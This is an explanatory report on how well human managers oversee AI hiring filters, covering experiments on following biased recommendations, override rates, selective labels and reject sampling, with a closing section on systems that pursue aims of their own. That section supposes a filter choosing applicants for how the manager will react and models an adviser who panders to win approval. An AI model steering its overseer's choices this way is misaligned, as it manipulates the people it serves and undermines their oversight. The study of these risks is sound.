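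Parasurama and Ipeirotis used records of real applications from about 799,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology companies. An average job attracted 233 applicants, of whom 36 passed the first screening and seven got beyond the first interview. They trained one model to predict the screeners' decisions and another to predict the hiring managers', then simulated what would happen if every shortlist had equal numbers of men and women.

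In jobs where women were a minority of applicants, they made up 31% of the pool on average and, by design, 50% of the simulated shortlists. But they were only 41% of those who passed the first interview, and 36% in engineering and technical jobs. The simulation assumed that managers had no gender bias, so bias among managers does not explain the drop.

The drop occurs because the manager's ratings correlate with the filter's scores. Fewer women than men applied, so filling half the list with women meant going further down the filter's ranking, and the women on the list had lower scores on average. A manager who looks for the same qualities the filter measures also rates them lower, which undoes part of the change. Women would keep their 50% share if her ratings were unrelated to the filter's scores, and the equal list would make no difference if the two matched perfectly. In the data, the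 correlation averaged 0.43, ranging from 0.35 in legal and public relations jobs to 0.49 in finance.

This differs from the running example, where the groups are the same size and only the deduction keeps one of them off the list. Adding the deduction back would give both groups the same scores, and an impartial manager would have no reason to reverse the correction. In the technology companies, the filter had to accept lower scores from women to make them half the list, even if the scores were fair.

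Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose a filter that selects candidates the manager would tend to overlook but who are still competitive by her standards. In their simulations, it raised the share of women considerably with little loss of quality, but no employer in the study tried it on real vacancies. A filter trained on the employer's past hiring decisions would instead favour the people the manager already tends to prefer.

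## Whether people judge independently inside the shortlist

In the two-stage model, the manager rates five applicants without looking at the filter's scores. But many employers' software shows a score, colour or ranking beside each name, so managers often see the filter's rating before they form their own opinion.

Seeing the scores can help her choose. If she gives them the same weight as her own ratings, the average quality of the hire rises from 1.32 to about 1.35, because the scores still carry some information about who is best of the five. Even if she gives them twice the weight, she does slightly better than if she ignored them. She does worse when the scores replace her own judgement. If she reads less carefully because the software has already graded everyone, and the validity of her ratings falls from 0.4 to 0.2, choosing by those ratings gives an average of only 1.12. If she just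 takes the top name, the average is 1.10.

### Following a biased recommendation

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct a screening tool that favours one racial group. The analysis covers 528 American adults recruited online. For each of four vacancies, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two CVs belonged to White men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and separate raters had judged all four about equally qualified. The researchers included a fifth candidate, with experience for a different job, to check that participants were paying attention.

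Participants saw no recommendations for the first vacancy. For the other three they saw, in random order, a neutral tool, a moderately biased one and a severely biased one. The neutral tool recommended one candidate from each group, while the severe one recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers took the strength of the moderate bias from their own tests of three real language models. This table gives the share of cases in which participants chose more White candidates than candidates from the other group:

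| The tool's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Always favour White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Always favour the other group | 9% | 14% |

Participants matched the moderate tool almost exactly. For high-status jobs, it favoured White candidates 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time. They resisted the severe tool a little, but still agreed with it in 85% to 91% of cases.

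The widely quoted figure of 90% is easy to misread. The severely biased tool recommended two people and participants had to choose three, so anyone who accepted both recommendations counted as favouring the tool's group, even if they chose the third person independently. To count as resisting, a participant had to reject one recommended candidate and choose both of the others. When 90% of choices favour the tool's group, that group gets about 63% of the interviews, compared with 50% under equal treatment and a maximum of 67%.

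Participants also lost nothing in candidate quality by following the tool, because the four qualified candidates were equally good. Someone with no preference among them could reasonably use a recommendation to break the tie. The experiment is strong evidence that people don't spontaneously correct for a bias, but it doesn't show whether they would pass over a clearly better candidate to follow the tool. Many participants were probably reading in a hurry, since the researchers had to discard the 15% of trials in which someone chose the unqualified candidate.

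Participants who said afterwards that the recommendations hadn't been important to them were still sometimes swayed by them. Severe bias that matched American stereotypes, with White candidates getting the high-status jobs, changed this group's choices by only 4% on average, while severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias more easily when they recognise it. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to make choices about 13% less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

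### Professionals who often ignored the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task or played a game about repaying a loan, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

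About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality in its predictions, and the rest had a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told those with an AI which kind it was, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more if they had always followed either AI.

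The AI still changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI, and turned into discrimination against women among those who used the generic AI, which strongly favoured men. The generic AI also led professionals to discriminate against Italian applicants. So the professionals overruled the AI very often without correcting its bias. Someone who rejects recommendations at random, or to suit her own tastes, reduces a bias but doesn't remove it. To correct it, she has to overrule the AI in the cases where the bias produced the recommendation.

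Gaudeul and colleagues call this behaviour algorithm aversion (reluctance to rely on an algorithm) rather than automation bias (the tendency to follow one blindly). The professionals' own preferences affected their choices just as much with an AI as without one. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of them said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

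People seem to have followed the AI more closely in one experiment than in the other, perhaps because the two gave them different grounds for choosing. Wilson and colleagues' candidates were nearly interchangeable, so the AI's recommendation was the most obvious difference between them. The European professionals saw a table of each applicant's education, income, interview score and other traits, held views about all of these, and had money at stake. A manager with five similar finalists is closer to the situation in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, while one whose finalists differ in ways she cares about is closer to that of the European professionals. The AI's bias affected the final choices in both experiments.

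### Order and displayed scores

The order of a list can influence people even when the list shows no scores. In Sühr and colleagues' TaskRabbit experiment, shuffling the same candidates changed whom people chose. The other candidates on the list may matter too. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova, 2024) cites evidence that human recruiters choose a candidate more often when the options include someone similar but clearly worse.

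Scores and ranks also make small differences look meaningful. Castleman and colleagues found that language models sometimes prefer one of two equally qualified candidates, so a manager who sees one candidate ranked above another can't tell whether the software found a real difference or broke a tie arbitrarily.

### Less effort with better AI

People have less reason to check an AI that is usually right. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this with a recruiter who can either accept the AI's assessment of an applicant or make an effort that always reveals the truth. In a simplified version, the effort is worthwhile to her only if the AI is wrong more than 10% of the time. If it is wrong 15% of the time, she checks every applicant and makes no mistakes. If a better AI is wrong only 8% of the time, she accepts all its assessments, and 8% of her decisions are wrong. Her choice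 is sensible given the effort involved, but her employer ends up with more wrong decisions than it would with the less accurate AI.

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had measured people's maths skills, so each decision had a right answer. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others each had an AI that was right 100%, about 85% or about 75% of the time, and they knew its accuracy.

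Recruiters with any of the AIs did better than those without one. But recruiters with the 75% AI were more accurate than those with the 85% AI on a ten-point measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The difference was not statistically significant when decisions were scored only as right or wrong. Recruiters with the 75% AI also spent more time on each application, and the most experienced of them accounted for much of the gain in accuracy.

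This is reasonable evidence that good AI reduces effort and weaker evidence that it makes decisions worse. It doesn't justify buying a worse filter for a shortlist. If an employer replaces a filter of validity 0.6 with one of 0.4, and the manager responds by raising her own validity from 0.4 to 0.6, the average quality of the hire still falls from 1.70 to 1.53.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a later experiment by Dell'Acqua and other researchers, run with the consulting firm BCG on 758 knowledge workers. AI improved their performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about equally difficult. If people can't tell these tasks apart, they don't know where to direct their effort, so paying more attention may not be enough.

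### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Not every departure from the AI's advice is a sign of healthy independence. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied what happened to the people whom managers hired against a test's advice. The data come from 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test graded each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the grade but could hire anyone they preferred.

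People hired after a firm introduced the test stayed in the job about 25% longer. This mattered to these firms because the median worker left after 99 days and the first weeks were paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted "exceptions", such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. Managers made 22% of the exceptions open to them on average. Those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time.

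The researchers checked whether these managers had good reasons, such as a weak set of green applicants that month, by looking at people whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed only about 4% longer, a difference that could be chance. In the quarter of cases with data on output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire people who got more done.

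These results are persuasive for this kind of job, though the researchers couldn't see job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, hiring a yellow one would look like an exception even though it was the only option. The managers also didn't usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A manager choosing a close colleague for a complicated job may know more about the applicants that a test misses. The finding concerns averages across managers, so some individual exceptions may well have been right.

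This evidence favours the defenders in one respect, because a shortlist filter that removed the red applicants would have prevented some exceptions that turned out badly. But the evidence supports the filter by casting doubt on the manager's judgement, which makes it harder to also call her the filter's overseer.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the most comprehensive evidence, covering many tasks besides hiring. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the AI gave its input first and a human made the final decision.

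People and AI together did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, they did 0.46 better with its advice than alone, but when the AI was better, giving people the final decision led to results 0.54 worse than the AI's alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Donahue and colleagues' model of shortlists produces the same pattern.

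Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. The type of task did matter. Choosing from a fixed set of options, as a manager with a shortlist does, produced losses, while creating something new produced gains too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Results varied greatly between experiments, and the losses may have shrunk over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect either way when they looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023. But in October 2026, Vaccaro and Almaatouq's *AutoAnalysis* introduced an automated version of the review that can add new studies as they appear, and it again found that human-AI combinations do better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two is better alone.

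An employer can't apply these averages directly. In most of the experiments, the AI advised on each case and removed nothing, and the person could have done the whole task alone, which a manager with 200 applications can't do. The comparison that still applies is between the manager's pick from the five and the filter's first choice. As AI improves, the human's final say will probably make the result worse in more decisions, unless she has information the AI lacks, which an interview may give her.

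### What an override rate can show

An employer might report that its managers often reject the filter's first choice, and offer this as proof that they judge for themselves. A critic might take a low rate as proof of rubber-stamping. The two-stage model shows why neither inference is safe:

| How the manager chooses from the five | How often she overrides the filter's first choice | Average quality of the hire |
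|---|---|---|
| Always takes the filter's first choice | 0% | 1.10 |
| Gives the scores and her own ratings equal weight | About 60% | 1.35 |
| Uses only her own ratings | 78% | 1.32 |
| Picks at random | 80% | 0.92 |

A careful manager and one who picks names at random override the filter at almost the same rate. The manager who does best overrides it less often than either.

Many overrides also change very little. The filter's first choice scores about half a standard deviation higher than its third. But with a validity of 0.4, this predicts a difference in quality of only 0.21 standard deviations, and the third-ranked applicant is the better one about 44% of the time. A manager who hires her may have spotted something the filter missed or may simply have liked her better, and the override rate is the same either way.

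Similarly, in Hoffman and colleagues' model, managers make more exceptions both when they have information the test doesn't capture and when they are more biased. The exception rate is informative only when the employer compares it with how the hires turn out. The European professionals, for example, would have looked like very independent overseers on override rates alone.

### Rating before seeing the score

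A better test records the manager's opinion before the filter's scores can influence it. The software hides the scores and shuffles the names, and she rates all five candidates after the interviews. The software saves her ratings, then shows her the scores and lets her revise. This takes little extra time because she has to assess the candidates anyway.

The employer can then see how far she moves toward the filter's score. If she first gives an applicant 5 out of 10, the filter gives 9 and she changes her rating to 7, she has closed half the gap. The employer can also compare these vacancies with others where she saw the scores from the start. If she and the filter each have a validity of 0.4 and make independent errors, her ratings should correlate with its scores at about 0.16 across the whole pool and only about 0.06 within the shortlist, where the scores vary little. A correlation of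 0.3 when she can see the scores would suggest anchoring. The employer would need at least 20 vacancies to tell 0.3 from 0.06 with any confidence.

It takes much longer to find out whether her revisions lead to better hires. The employer learns how well an applicant does the job only if it hires them, so it would need to compare her first and revised ratings with job performance across many hires.

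Hiring research offers little direct evidence on this design. More generally, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) says there is limited understanding of when and why people and AI together outperform either alone, and calls for research that tests how people learn from working with AI. An employer could also have the manager rate the five candidates without seeing the AI's scores, then use a formula to average her ratings with those scores. In the model, this gives the same 1.35 as a manager who weighs the scores perfectly, without relying on her to do so. But the formula would then make the final choice, with her ratings as only one of its inputs.

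The experiments above contain weaker versions of the test. Wilson and colleagues' participants made their first choices without AI, but from different candidates, so we don't know what each participant would have chosen from the later lists without it. The European professionals stated which kinds of applicant they preferred before they saw any recommendations, and the AI still influenced them. Committing to criteria in advance apparently doesn't prevent that influence, so a manager may need to commit to a rating of each candidate.

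Even ratings made without the scores may not be fully independent. The manager knows that all five candidates passed the filter, so she may assume they are all suitable. The AI may also have shaped what she looks for. NYU Tandon's *Hiring Is Now AI Vs. AI* describes research by Bellini, Black and Surati, who call AI an "invisible architect" of recruitment because it influences how employers define jobs and evaluate candidates. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) raises a similar problem in research, where a human and an AI may agree because both rely on the same literature and assumptions. If one language model wrote the job description and another scored the CVs against it, a manager who carefully applies that description could repeat the filter's mistakes without seeing the scores.

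## Whether anyone can see what the filter removed

No matter how independently the manager judges the shortlist, a year later her employer knows how well only one of the 200 applicants does the job. It has interview notes on four others. For the remaining 195, it has only applications and scores, which don't show how those people would have performed.

### Why ordinary records can't reveal wrongful rejections

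Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. A label is the recorded outcome of a case, such as whether a new employee did well. The problem arises when an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether he would have shown up or committed another crime, and these are the outcomes that risk-assessment software has to predict. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, lending, child welfare and hiring.

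If 90 of an employer's last 100 hires turned out well, that figure would be the same whether the filter had removed ten better applicants or a thousand. Comparing the filter's scores with outcomes on the shortlist doesn't help much either, because shortlisted people all have similar scores (range restriction). A correlation of 0.4 between scores and outcomes among all applicants shrinks to about 0.15 on the shortlist, and a correlation of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.07. The employer would need outcomes for several hundred shortlisted people to tell two such filters apart.

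Researchers can sometimes estimate the missing outcomes from those of similar people who passed the filter. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail, even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. If an employer never interviews anyone below a strict cut-off, it has no outcomes from similar people to use. Estimation is also harder when human decision-makers act on things that nobody recorded, such as a defendant's manner in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still treats this problem as only partly solvable.

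*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses disagreement between people. If one recruiter rejects the kind of applicant whom another interviews, the second recruiter's interviews provide some evidence about the applicants the first one rejected. An employer that replaces twenty recruiters with a single filter loses this evidence.

### Two cases in which the rejected got in

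The surest way to learn how rejected people would have done is to admit some of them. The US Army Air Forces did this in 1943. Applicants for aircrew training normally had to pass a written qualifying exam, which removed between a quarter and a half of them at different times, and then a set of classification tests, which removed more. In a chapter of *The Classification Program* (DuBois, 1947), the psychologist Robert Thorndike explains that because of this screening, it was impossible to get training records for the kind of man the tests eliminated. Psychologists could estimate the missing results with formulas, but he wanted to check the formulas' assumptions. He also thought laymen would find real trainees' results more convincing than a calculation.

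The Air Forces therefore recruited about 1,300 men for pilot training regardless of their test scores. Examining boards offered applicants the chance to skip a college course and start flying sooner. They took volunteers aged 18 to 27 who passed the physical examination and had no criminal record. The men's test scores stayed off their service records, so instructors couldn't treat the low scorers differently.

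Of the 751 men who had passed the qualifying exam, 211 (28%) graduated as pilots, compared with 45 (9%) of the 520 who had failed it. The exam's validity for predicting graduation was about 0.50 in the whole group and 0.43 among the men who had passed the exam. The range-restriction formula predicts about 0.39 from the spread of their scores, which is roughly right. The drop was modest because the exam had removed only the bottom 42% of the group, whereas the filter in the running example removes 97.5% of the pool.

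The exam would have wrongly rejected 45 of the 256 men who became pilots, or about 18%. But to find those 45, the Air Forces had to take on another 475 who did not graduate. The combined score from the classification tests, which ran from 1 to 9, separated the men more sharply. None of the 150 men who scored 1 graduated, and only 16 of the 291 who scored 2 or 3 did.

An officer spent about three months investigating those 16, along with 15 high scorers who had failed. Nearly all the reports on the low scorers who graduated mentioned strong motivation, and about two thirds mentioned good or considerate instructors. He knew how each man had done, so hindsight may have influenced him. But if he was right, these men succeeded partly because of something the tests hardly measured, and studying their scores more closely would not have identified them.

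The second case happened by accident. In 1979 the University of Texas Medical School at Houston had to enlarge its entering class after selecting students, and filled the extra places with applicants it had first turned down. *Medical School Performance of Initially Rejected Students* (DeVaul et al., 1987) compared the two groups and found no meaningful difference in performance.

The school had interviewed both groups before choosing between them, so this result is mainly evidence about the final choice rather than the first screening. It suggests that the interviews and the committee's ranking added little to the earlier screening. If a manager's ratings were equally uninformative, her hires would be no better than a random draw from the shortlist. However, this was one class at one school, and grades may miss qualities that interviewers were right to look for. Structured interviews also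 have a much better record.

### How to draw and judge a reject sample

Few employers would hire people they had rejected in order to test their filter, but they can at least read some of the applications. A *reject sample* is a random draw from what the filter removed, which people then judge to estimate how many wrongful rejections there were. It needs more than one vacancy to be useful. Take an employer that fills 100 jobs a year, each with 200 applicants and a shortlist of five. It receives 20,000 applications, shortlists 500 and rejects 19,500. The procedure has five steps:

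1. Before reading anything, decide what counts as a good applicant, such as someone the manager would have wanted to interview.
2. Draw 300 of the 19,500 rejections at random, so that each has the same chance of selection.
3. Shuffle them together with a sample of shortlisted applications, and hide every score and decision.
4. Have someone who knows the jobs judge each application.
5. Work out the share of good applicants among the 300 and apply it to all 19,500.

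If three of the 300 sampled applicants are good, the rate is 1%, which means about 195 wrongful rejections in total. Chance could easily have made the three a one or a seven, so the 95% range for the total is wide, roughly 40 to 570. A sample of 1,200 with 12 good applicants would give the same estimate but narrow the range to about 100 to 340.

Even if only 1% of rejected applicants were good, the filter may have missed a large share of all the good applicants, so the employer also needs to know how many it passed. Suppose we estimate from the same reviewer's judgements that 200 of the 500 shortlisted people are good. The filter then missed about 195 of 395 good applicants, or 49%. If it had wrongly rejected 40, the miss rate would be 17%, and if it had wrongly rejected 570, the rate would be 74%.

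At three minutes each, reading 300 rejected applications takes 15 hours, while reading all the rejections would take 975. The sample measures the filter's mistakes but corrects very few of them. The employer can contact the three people it found, if they are still looking for work, but the other 192 or so remain unknown. To help similar applicants in future, the employer has to change the process, perhaps by passing more people or by finding out what the three have in common.

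### What lawyers do with discarded documents

Lawyers have a lot of practice checking what a filter removed. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents it holds, sometimes from a collection of millions. Software scores the documents, lawyers read the ones it selects, and often nobody reads the rest. Lawyers check the discarded documents with an *elusion test*, in which they read a random sample and count the relevant ones. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR*, from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes elusion tests as being used alongside other validation methods or even replacing them.

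*Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study that made the need for such tests clear. Lawyers and paralegals searched a collection about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found only 20%. The results looked good to them because 79% of what they retrieved was relevant. A manager who sees five decent applicants on a shortlist could make the same mistake and assume that it includes most of the good ones.

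Grossman and Cormack give a model procedure, adapted from a 2018 court order. It samples 400 documents that the review marked as relevant, 400 that lawyers read and set aside, and 1,600 that the software excluded. If a keyword search removed documents beforehand, it also samples 1,600 of those. A lawyer who knows the case judges the documents in shuffled order, without knowing which group each came from. If none of the 1,600 excluded by the software is relevant, then with 95% confidence at most 0.23% of everything the software excluded is relevant. In the hiring example, the same result would mean at most about 45 wrongful rejections.

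The elusion rate, which is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, can be misleading on its own. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a search that discards everything has an elusion rate of just 1%. ACEDS's *The elusion illusion and the AI revolution* recommends sampling the documents that people reviewed as well as the discarded ones.

Losses also build up from stage to stage. In one of Grossman and Cormack's examples, keywords, software and human reviewers each keep 85% of the relevant documents that reach them, so only 61% survive all three. In hiring, an employer that samples only the filter's rejections won't count the good applicants that an earlier yes/no question about qualifications removed.

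Under the model procedure, the other side in the lawsuit receives the results, including any missed documents that aren't legally privileged, and can ask the court to intervene if it thinks the search was inadequate. Rejected applicants rarely see comparable results, so an employer has less reason to run the test and can more easily publish only the flattering number. Even in lawsuits, the judgements used for validation are seldom independent, according to *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024).

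Medical researchers have a similar task when they screen thousands of abstracts for a systematic review, which aims to find every relevant study on a question. They measure *recall*, the share of relevant studies that the screening keeps. To test a screening tool, they can run it on the abstracts from a finished review in which people read every abstract, and count how many of the studies included in that review the tool would have kept. An employer could do the same with an old vacancy for which recruiters read every application.

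In a new review, nobody knows the full set of relevant studies, and the screeners have to decide when to stop reading down the ranking. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) studied the same decision in document review and found that most stopping rules lacked valid statistical guarantees. They proposed new rules based on random samples.

### When the reviewer is wrong

These estimates assume that the reviewer's judgement is correct. Grossman and Cormack report that when two equally competent teams review the same documents, one team marks as relevant at most about 70% of the documents that the other does. Recruiters reading CVs may well disagree as much.

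Such errors matter most when good applicants are rare among the rejections. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 1% of unsuitable applicants. In a sample of 300 that contains no good applicants, she would still approve about three, so the estimate of 195 wrongful rejections could come entirely from her mistakes. She could also overlook good applicants, which would make the estimate too low.

Requiring approval from at least two of three reviewers would cut false approvals from 1% to about 0.03% if their errors were independent. Grossman and Cormack say that document reviewers rarely do this. An employer could save time by having one reviewer read everything and two more read only what the first approves, but this would not recover the good applicants the first reviewer overlooked.

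Adding reviewers doesn't correct an error they all share. Suppose a filter learned from recruiters who undervalue military experience, and the same recruiters review a sample of the applications it rejected. They will probably agree that the filter was right to remove someone who ran an army supply depot. They would then find few wrongful rejections, because the filter learned its bias from them. Reviewers from another department might help, but they would still be judging an application rather than how well someone does the job.

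### Checking every flagged proposal at "la Caixa"

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity, has people check every proposal that its filter marks for rejection. Its biomedical programme receives between 500 and 700 proposals a year and funds roughly 5% to 7% of them. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how three language models, trained on past proposals and their peer review scores, sort new proposals into three classes. If all three models place a proposal in the bottom class, two experts who know the programme look at it. It goes on to full peer review if either expert has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it.

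In 2022 the foundation tested this alongside its normal process, in which every proposal got peer review, so it could see what happened to proposals the models would have removed. All three models flagged 116 of the 546 proposals. The experts chose to keep 30 of those, none of which reached the final interviews. But they also agreed to discard a flagged proposal that later won funding, and they would have discarded another eventual winner from the 13 unflagged proposals that the foundation had mixed in.

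The numbers are small, but they give little support to the human check, because the experts rescued 30 flagged proposals that failed and missed the one that succeeded. The filter did better, since only one of the 116 proposals it flagged won funding, while a random 116 would have contained about six winners at the programme's usual success rate. Both winners that the experts would have discarded were unlike the projects that normally succeed in the programme, and models trained on past successes are known to be weak at recognising such projects.

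The experts knew that the models had flagged most of the proposals they were reading, and they worried that knowing this would prejudice them. The foundation replied that without this knowledge they would have to do a full review, which would defeat the purpose. It also told them that sending a weak proposal to peer review does much less harm than discarding a good one. That instruction is sensible for people whose job is to rescue proposals, but it means that their verdicts can't also serve as a blind estimate of how many good proposals the filter flags.

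The foundation began using the system to screen real proposals in 2023. The models flagged 98 of 493 proposals, and the experts returned 35 of those to the competition. One of the 35 reached the interviews, and none won funding. The other 63 never got peer review, so nobody can find out whether any deserved a grant. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues also expect later versions of the models to learn from discarded proposals as examples of weak work, even though these have no review scores. If the experts wrongly discard a proposal, the models could then learn to flag others like it.

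Applicants can't appeal. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, who all work for the foundation or its contractors, call this their major concern. The system is still in use, and Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that it flagged 122 of 714 applications in 2025. The foundation could learn more about its mistakes by sending a few randomly chosen flagged proposals to ordinary peer reviewers each year without telling them which had been flagged.

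### Interviewing random or uncertain applicants

An employer can do something similar by giving one of the five shortlist places to a randomly chosen applicant whom the filter rejected, without telling the manager which one. In the two-stage model, this person gets the job about 12% of the time, and the average quality of the hire falls from 1.32 to about 1.24. Over 100 vacancies, the employer would get interview ratings for 100 rejected applicants and job records for about 12. The ratings would be better evidence than a quick reading of 100 applications, and the job records would be better still. The drawbacks are that hires would be somewhat weaker on average and 100 people would lose the fifth place on a shortlist.

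Choosing applicants about whom the filter is uncertain may be less wasteful. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) describes a model that adds a bonus to an applicant's score when its data include few similar people. Suppose the model predicts that applicants of a familiar kind have a 30% chance of being hired if interviewed, and that the true figure could plausibly be as high as 33%. For an unfamiliar kind, it predicts 22%, but the true figure could plausibly be as high as 40%. An ordinary model would pick the first kind because 30% is higher than 22%, while this one picks the second because 40% is higher than 33%. If the interviews go badly, the upper figure for the unfamiliar kind falls and the model stops choosing such applicants.

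They tried this on past applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company had received nearly 90,000 applications over 40 months and rejected about 95% of them at the first screening, according to MIT Sloan. The table compares the company's recruiters with an ordinary model and with the exploring one:

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
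|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model's interviewees were five percentage points less likely to be hired than the ordinary model's, but the exploring model still did far better than the recruiters. It also chose many more Black and Hispanic applicants without a quota, because it had less data on groups that the company had rarely interviewed. Versions of the model that weren't given applicants' race, ethnicity or gender also chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

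The hiring rates are estimates, since Li and colleagues also had the selective labels problem. Most of the applicants their models chose had never been interviewed, so the researchers inferred those applicants' results from similar ones who had. This works only if the screeners hadn't selected people for good qualities missing from the data. The researchers could check this because the company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were stricter than others. If screeners could see such qualities, the strict ones would have picked better people, but their picks did no better than those of lenient screeners.

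This makes the estimates fairly credible, though no company had yet used the model to choose real interviewees. "Hired" also means that someone received and accepted an offer, not that they did the job well. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small number of employees, and these were consistent with the estimates.

A model of this kind explores only where it estimates that its own predictions are uncertain. If past data led it to score a whole group low with high confidence, it would rarely select anyone from that group for an interview. A random draw can still include them, but the employer would have to interview many more unsuitable people for each suitable one it found.

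## When the system has aims of its own

A filter has an aim of its own, in a sense, when it selects applicants partly for how the manager will respond to them, which an inaccurate or biased filter need not do. For example, a recruitment platform might earn a fee for each hire, so its software favours people whom managers tend to accept. Or developers might train a model on which of its past shortlists managers approved. Economists and political scientists studied people in a similar position long before AI.

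### Proposals with a bad alternative

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a committee, called the agenda setter, that proposes a public budget. Voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a fallback set by law, such as zero or last year's amount. The committee wants to spend as much as possible, perhaps because its members believe in the service they run.

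In a simple example, a single voter has an ideal budget of 4 and likes a budget less the further it is from 4. If the fallback is 0, she prefers anything between 0 and 8 to rejection, so the committee can propose 7.9 and she will vote for it. With a fallback of 2 the committee can get almost 6, and with a fallback of 3 almost 5. If the fallback is already 4, it can't get any increase.

The committee therefore gains power as the fallback gets worse. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge, and the worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one. They also proposed a test using school districts in Oregon, where the fallback budget depended on the district's finances in 1916. They predicted that districts with a low fallback would spend more, but they had not yet run the test.

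A hiring manager who rejects everyone on the list is left with an empty post, so if her team badly needs someone, she will accept almost anyone on it. Having five names to choose from doesn't protect her if one system picked all five with the same aim. Similarly, the committee could offer the voter budgets of 7.9, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and she would choose 7.9. She would understand every option and be free to reject them all, but she would still approve nearly twice what she wanted.

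### Advisers who recommend what looks good

The voter knows what each budget is worth to her, but in *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), only the adviser knows how good the options are. He agrees with the decision-maker about which option is best, but he gets nothing if she rejects them all, like a recruiter who is paid only if someone is hired.

In their example, project 1 is worth 1 or 7 and project 2 is worth 4 or 6, with equal probability in each case. Rejecting both is worth 5.2 to the decision-maker. If the adviser always recommended the better project, she would know that project 1 was worth 7 when he recommended it, and that project 2 was worth 5 on average when he recommended that. She would accept project 1 and reject project 2. This tempts him to recommend project 1 even when it is worth only 1, because he would rather have 1 than nothing.

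In the model's equilibrium, neither the adviser nor the decision-maker can do better by changing strategy. When project 1 is worth 1 and project 2 is worth 4, the adviser recommends project 1 a third of the time. The decision-maker always accepts project 1 but accepts project 2 only a quarter of the time. In one case out of 12, she ends up with a project worth 1 when she could have had 5.2 by rejecting both. Che and colleagues call this pandering. The adviser panders towards project 1, even though it is worth less on average, because it looks better when he recommends it.

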